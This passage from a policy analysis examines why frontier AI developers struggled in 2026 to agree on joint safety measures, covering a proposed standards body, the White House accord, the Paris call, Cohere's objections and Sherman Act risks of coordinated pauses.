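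The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. It was not clear what the body could do to a company that ignored its standards.

According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire leading experts and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. No formula for dividing the bill is public, but dividing it is unlikely to be the hardest part. Even if the body cost as much as FINRA, about $1.6 billion a year, three equal shares would be about $540 million each. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 30 times that share.

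The standards themselves could cost far more. A 30-day review costs little if the developer would have spent those days testing the model anyway, but it could cost a lot if the model was otherwise ready to sell.

Without federal oversight, the body also has less power over its members. Brokers cannot easily leave FINRA, but an AI developer could leave a private body if it found the standards too expensive. Members might therefore approve only standards that are cheap for all of them.

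### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as continuing the government's policy of self-regulation. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies committed to internal controls to track what their models can do, internal teams for this work, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams.

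Members of the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, which CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies plan to have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

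The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment.

The accord shows that rivals can agree quickly on a safety text, but it gave them little to bargain over. Each company hires its own auditor and sets up its own committee, so they had no shared bill to divide. No company has to delay a model for longer than the others. The accord's quick adoption is therefore weak evidence that the same companies could agree on a waiting period.

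### Who objected or stayed out

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. He objected to a few companies from one country setting the standards and the speed limit for everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

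Gomez has a commercial reason to complain, since standards written by larger rivals would probably suit their products better than his. But in November Cohere did sign a different agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security. It was backed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. Gomez therefore seems willing to accept some safety duties when Cohere is a party to the agreement, though it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce them.

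Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. It is unclear why. Google is unlikely to object to common safety standards in general, because it is helping to plan a body that would write them. Meta signed the White House accord, and its chief scientist signed the July statement. But Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, which make up half of the companies in the accord, are not among the three reported to be planning the standards body.

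Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and had no basis in science. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and could lose sales if they slowed down. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Both Nvidia and Trump still signed the accord, so signing it is not good evidence that a signer believes in the danger.

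On 4 December, King Charles presented another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, to a meeting that included executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Almost anyone could accept this, because it leaves open whether a share is proportionate to revenue, capability or the risk a company creates. The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI.

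### Which agreements antitrust law puts at risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are normally illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this group because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

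The risk depends on how the developers design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer stops work on that model, and other developers then stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme and considers a law that would make a pause compulsory.

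| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs its own contract with a common auditor, who can trigger a pause | Easier to defend than a formal pact, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court could treat the promise as illegal per se |
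| A law requires developers to stop at a certain threshold | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineering association once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because most of the people at risk are not party to any transaction. But the developers would still face years of lawsuits and possibly triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

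In the running example, a deal in which A waits 4 weeks and B waits 8 would be a direct promise between rivals about release dates, and a payment from A to B would probably add to the antitrust risk. Sharing the cost of a testing body looks much safer, but Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing.

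Antitrust law also makes it harder to prevent cheating. Developers trust a pause more if it includes firm commitments, inspections and penalties, but Felstead points out that these features also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Notes from a meeting about how many weeks each company should wait could also be damaging evidence, so company lawyers may advise against holding one. If they do, the companies will not quarrel publicly over who waits, however strongly they disagree.

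In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He suggested that the government give leading developers antitrust waivers. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. These positions are compatible, because OpenAI can admit outside evaluators on its own but would need an agreement with Anthropic to jointly limit the pace of development.

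Gomez opposes a waiver because it would let a small group of companies write the rules. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but suggests a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. In an earlier article for Lawfare, he proposed safe harbours, which would protect companies that cooperate in specified ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several respondents asked for protection for joint work on AI safety.

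### Why agreement stalled

It can be hard to tell why a joint safety measure failed, even years later. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, called on AI developers to pause the training of powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead and Amodei give different reasons, though neither blames a dispute over who would bear the cost. Felstead argues that no developer could be confident the others would follow, which would make the obstacle doubt, as in the stag hunt. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. If so, there was little or no surplus to divide.

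The failures of 2026 probably had several causes. The table gives the explanation that fits the public evidence best at each point.

| Where agreement stalled | Likeliest explanation | Evidence of conflict over costs |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight of the standards body | Opposition inside the Trump administration | Weak |
| A joint limit on pace | Doubt about compliance, antitrust law and competition with China | Some, but indirect |
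| Cohere's support for coordination among the largest developers | A dispute over who writes the rules | Fairly strong |
| Google's and Meta's signatures on the Paris call | Unknown | None |

**Federal oversight.** Hassabis and Amodei had something like a bargaining problem, because both wanted a new body but preferred different designs, though this doesn't seem to have stopped them. In his post on X, Amodei said he also supported a body like FINRA, and Anthropic then joined the talks on one. By Stan's account, it was the administration that could not agree. The companies may have lobbied officials against versions they disliked, which could make a dispute over costs look like political opposition, but there is no public evidence that they did.

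The evidence strongly supports fear of cheating as an obstacle to a joint limit on pace. The July signatories said that intense competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Anthropic made its offer to pause conditional on verification, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to checking any commitment on pace. According to UA.News, he argued in November that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. These statements come from people who want a slowdown and have a reason to explain why they have not started one. But the statements are consistent with what the companies did, since Anthropic and OpenAI began with outside evaluators, who could later check whether a developer was keeping a promise to wait.

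Legal caution is also a plausible obstacle because a direct promise to slow down carries the greatest antitrust risk. It cannot be the only obstacle, since the companies could have jointly asked Congress for one specific law. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI published different proposals on the same day in November.

Chinese competition limits how much the companies could gain from an agreement. A developer that slows down alone can delay only by the length of its lead over its American rivals, which is rarely more than a few months, without falling behind them. If all the American developers slowed down together, they could delay by the length of their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at no more than 6–12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up 12–23% of a lead of that size. Developers who think the lead is shorter, or who worry more about losing it, may see little to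 gain from a joint delay and could reject any waiting period even if they trusted their American rivals completely.

There is also some evidence of a conflict over who should bear the burden. The two November proposals would burden different companies, and each comes from a company that would be affected by the outcome. But companies that propose different rules may still be willing to compromise, and neither is known to have rejected the other's plan. Amodei's wish to slow only the very best models is also hard to explain as a bargaining tactic, because a leader trying to reduce its share of the burden would insist that followers wait too. He may have been sincere, or he may have expected a definition of "the very best" that would include OpenAI and Google. His post also did not commit Anthropic to anything.

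Disbelief in the risk does not explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions well, because both say they have paused or delayed work at considerable cost. They may still disagree about how large the danger is, and therefore how long a delay it justifies. Disbelief better explains Huang's position and the government's reluctance to require a slowdown.

A purely commercial motive is harder to rule out. WPXI reported that Anthropic completed an $81 billion share offering on 19 November and announced its six-week delay 11 days later. The delay therefore could not have deterred buyers in that offering. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both companies have taken steps of the kind Sacks demanded, but outsiders cannot verify how much either gave up.

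Cohere's objection is the clearest case of disagreement over terms. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Whoever writes the rules can influence which companies bear the cost. It is less clear whether Cohere would accept rules written by the largest developers if the only alternative were no rules. If it would not, there is no deal that Cohere and the larger companies all prefer to having none, so they don't have a bargaining problem in the strict sense.

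The lack of a public fight over who should wait is only weak evidence that costs do not matter. In Fearon's model, parties have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they could not enforce. The AI developers are so far planning a body for tests, incident reports and auditors. A company would gain less by cheating on any of these than by breaking a waiting period, and they also carry less legal risk. If inspection and legal protection improve, the developers may move on to release dates and find that they disagree about who should wait.

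### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about what the companies would do if circumstances changed.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Conflict over costs | Developers propose rival versions, and each would accept the other's version rather than have none |
| Fear of cheating | Developers settle the terms but do not start until they can check on one another |
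| Disbelief in the risk | A developer accepts only versions that cost it almost nothing |
| Legal caution | Talks speed up soon after a waiver, new guidelines or a law |
| Political opposition | Developers agree among themselves, and officials block or weaken the result |
| Commercial motive | A developer prefers no rule to one that burdens it as much as its rivals |

Changes in the companies' ranking would be especially informative. If Anthropic fell behind and still argued for slowing only the best models, its position would look self-serving, because the rule would mostly burden others. If it took the lead and began to demand that followers wait too, that would suggest a conflict over costs. A company that supported the same rule whether it was ahead or behind would show that it cared about more than its own share of the costs.

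New antitrust guidelines would provide another test of what is holding up an agreement. If the government clearly allowed safety pauses and the developers still had no agreement a year later, legal caution could not have been the only obstacle. Embedded evaluators could similarly test whether fear of cheating is the obstacle. If evaluators at every major developer could confirm within days whether that developer had broken a waiting period, and the talks still dragged on over thresholds and exemptions, they would look much more like a war of attrition.

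These tests are imperfect because several things could change at once. A single new law might remove the antitrust risk, compel compliance and determine who waits. If a slowdown followed, it would be hard to tell which obstacle had mattered most.

Successive drafts of the standards body's rules would be the best direct evidence, because they could show whether the companies kept changing the fees and thresholds or the provisions on inspection. Internal forecasts would show whether a company that called a delay too costly believed it. Investigators or courts might one day obtain such documents, as they often do in antitrust cases. Until then, accounts from people close to the talks warrant some caution, because a company that is holding out has good reason to tell reporters that its rivals cannot be trusted.
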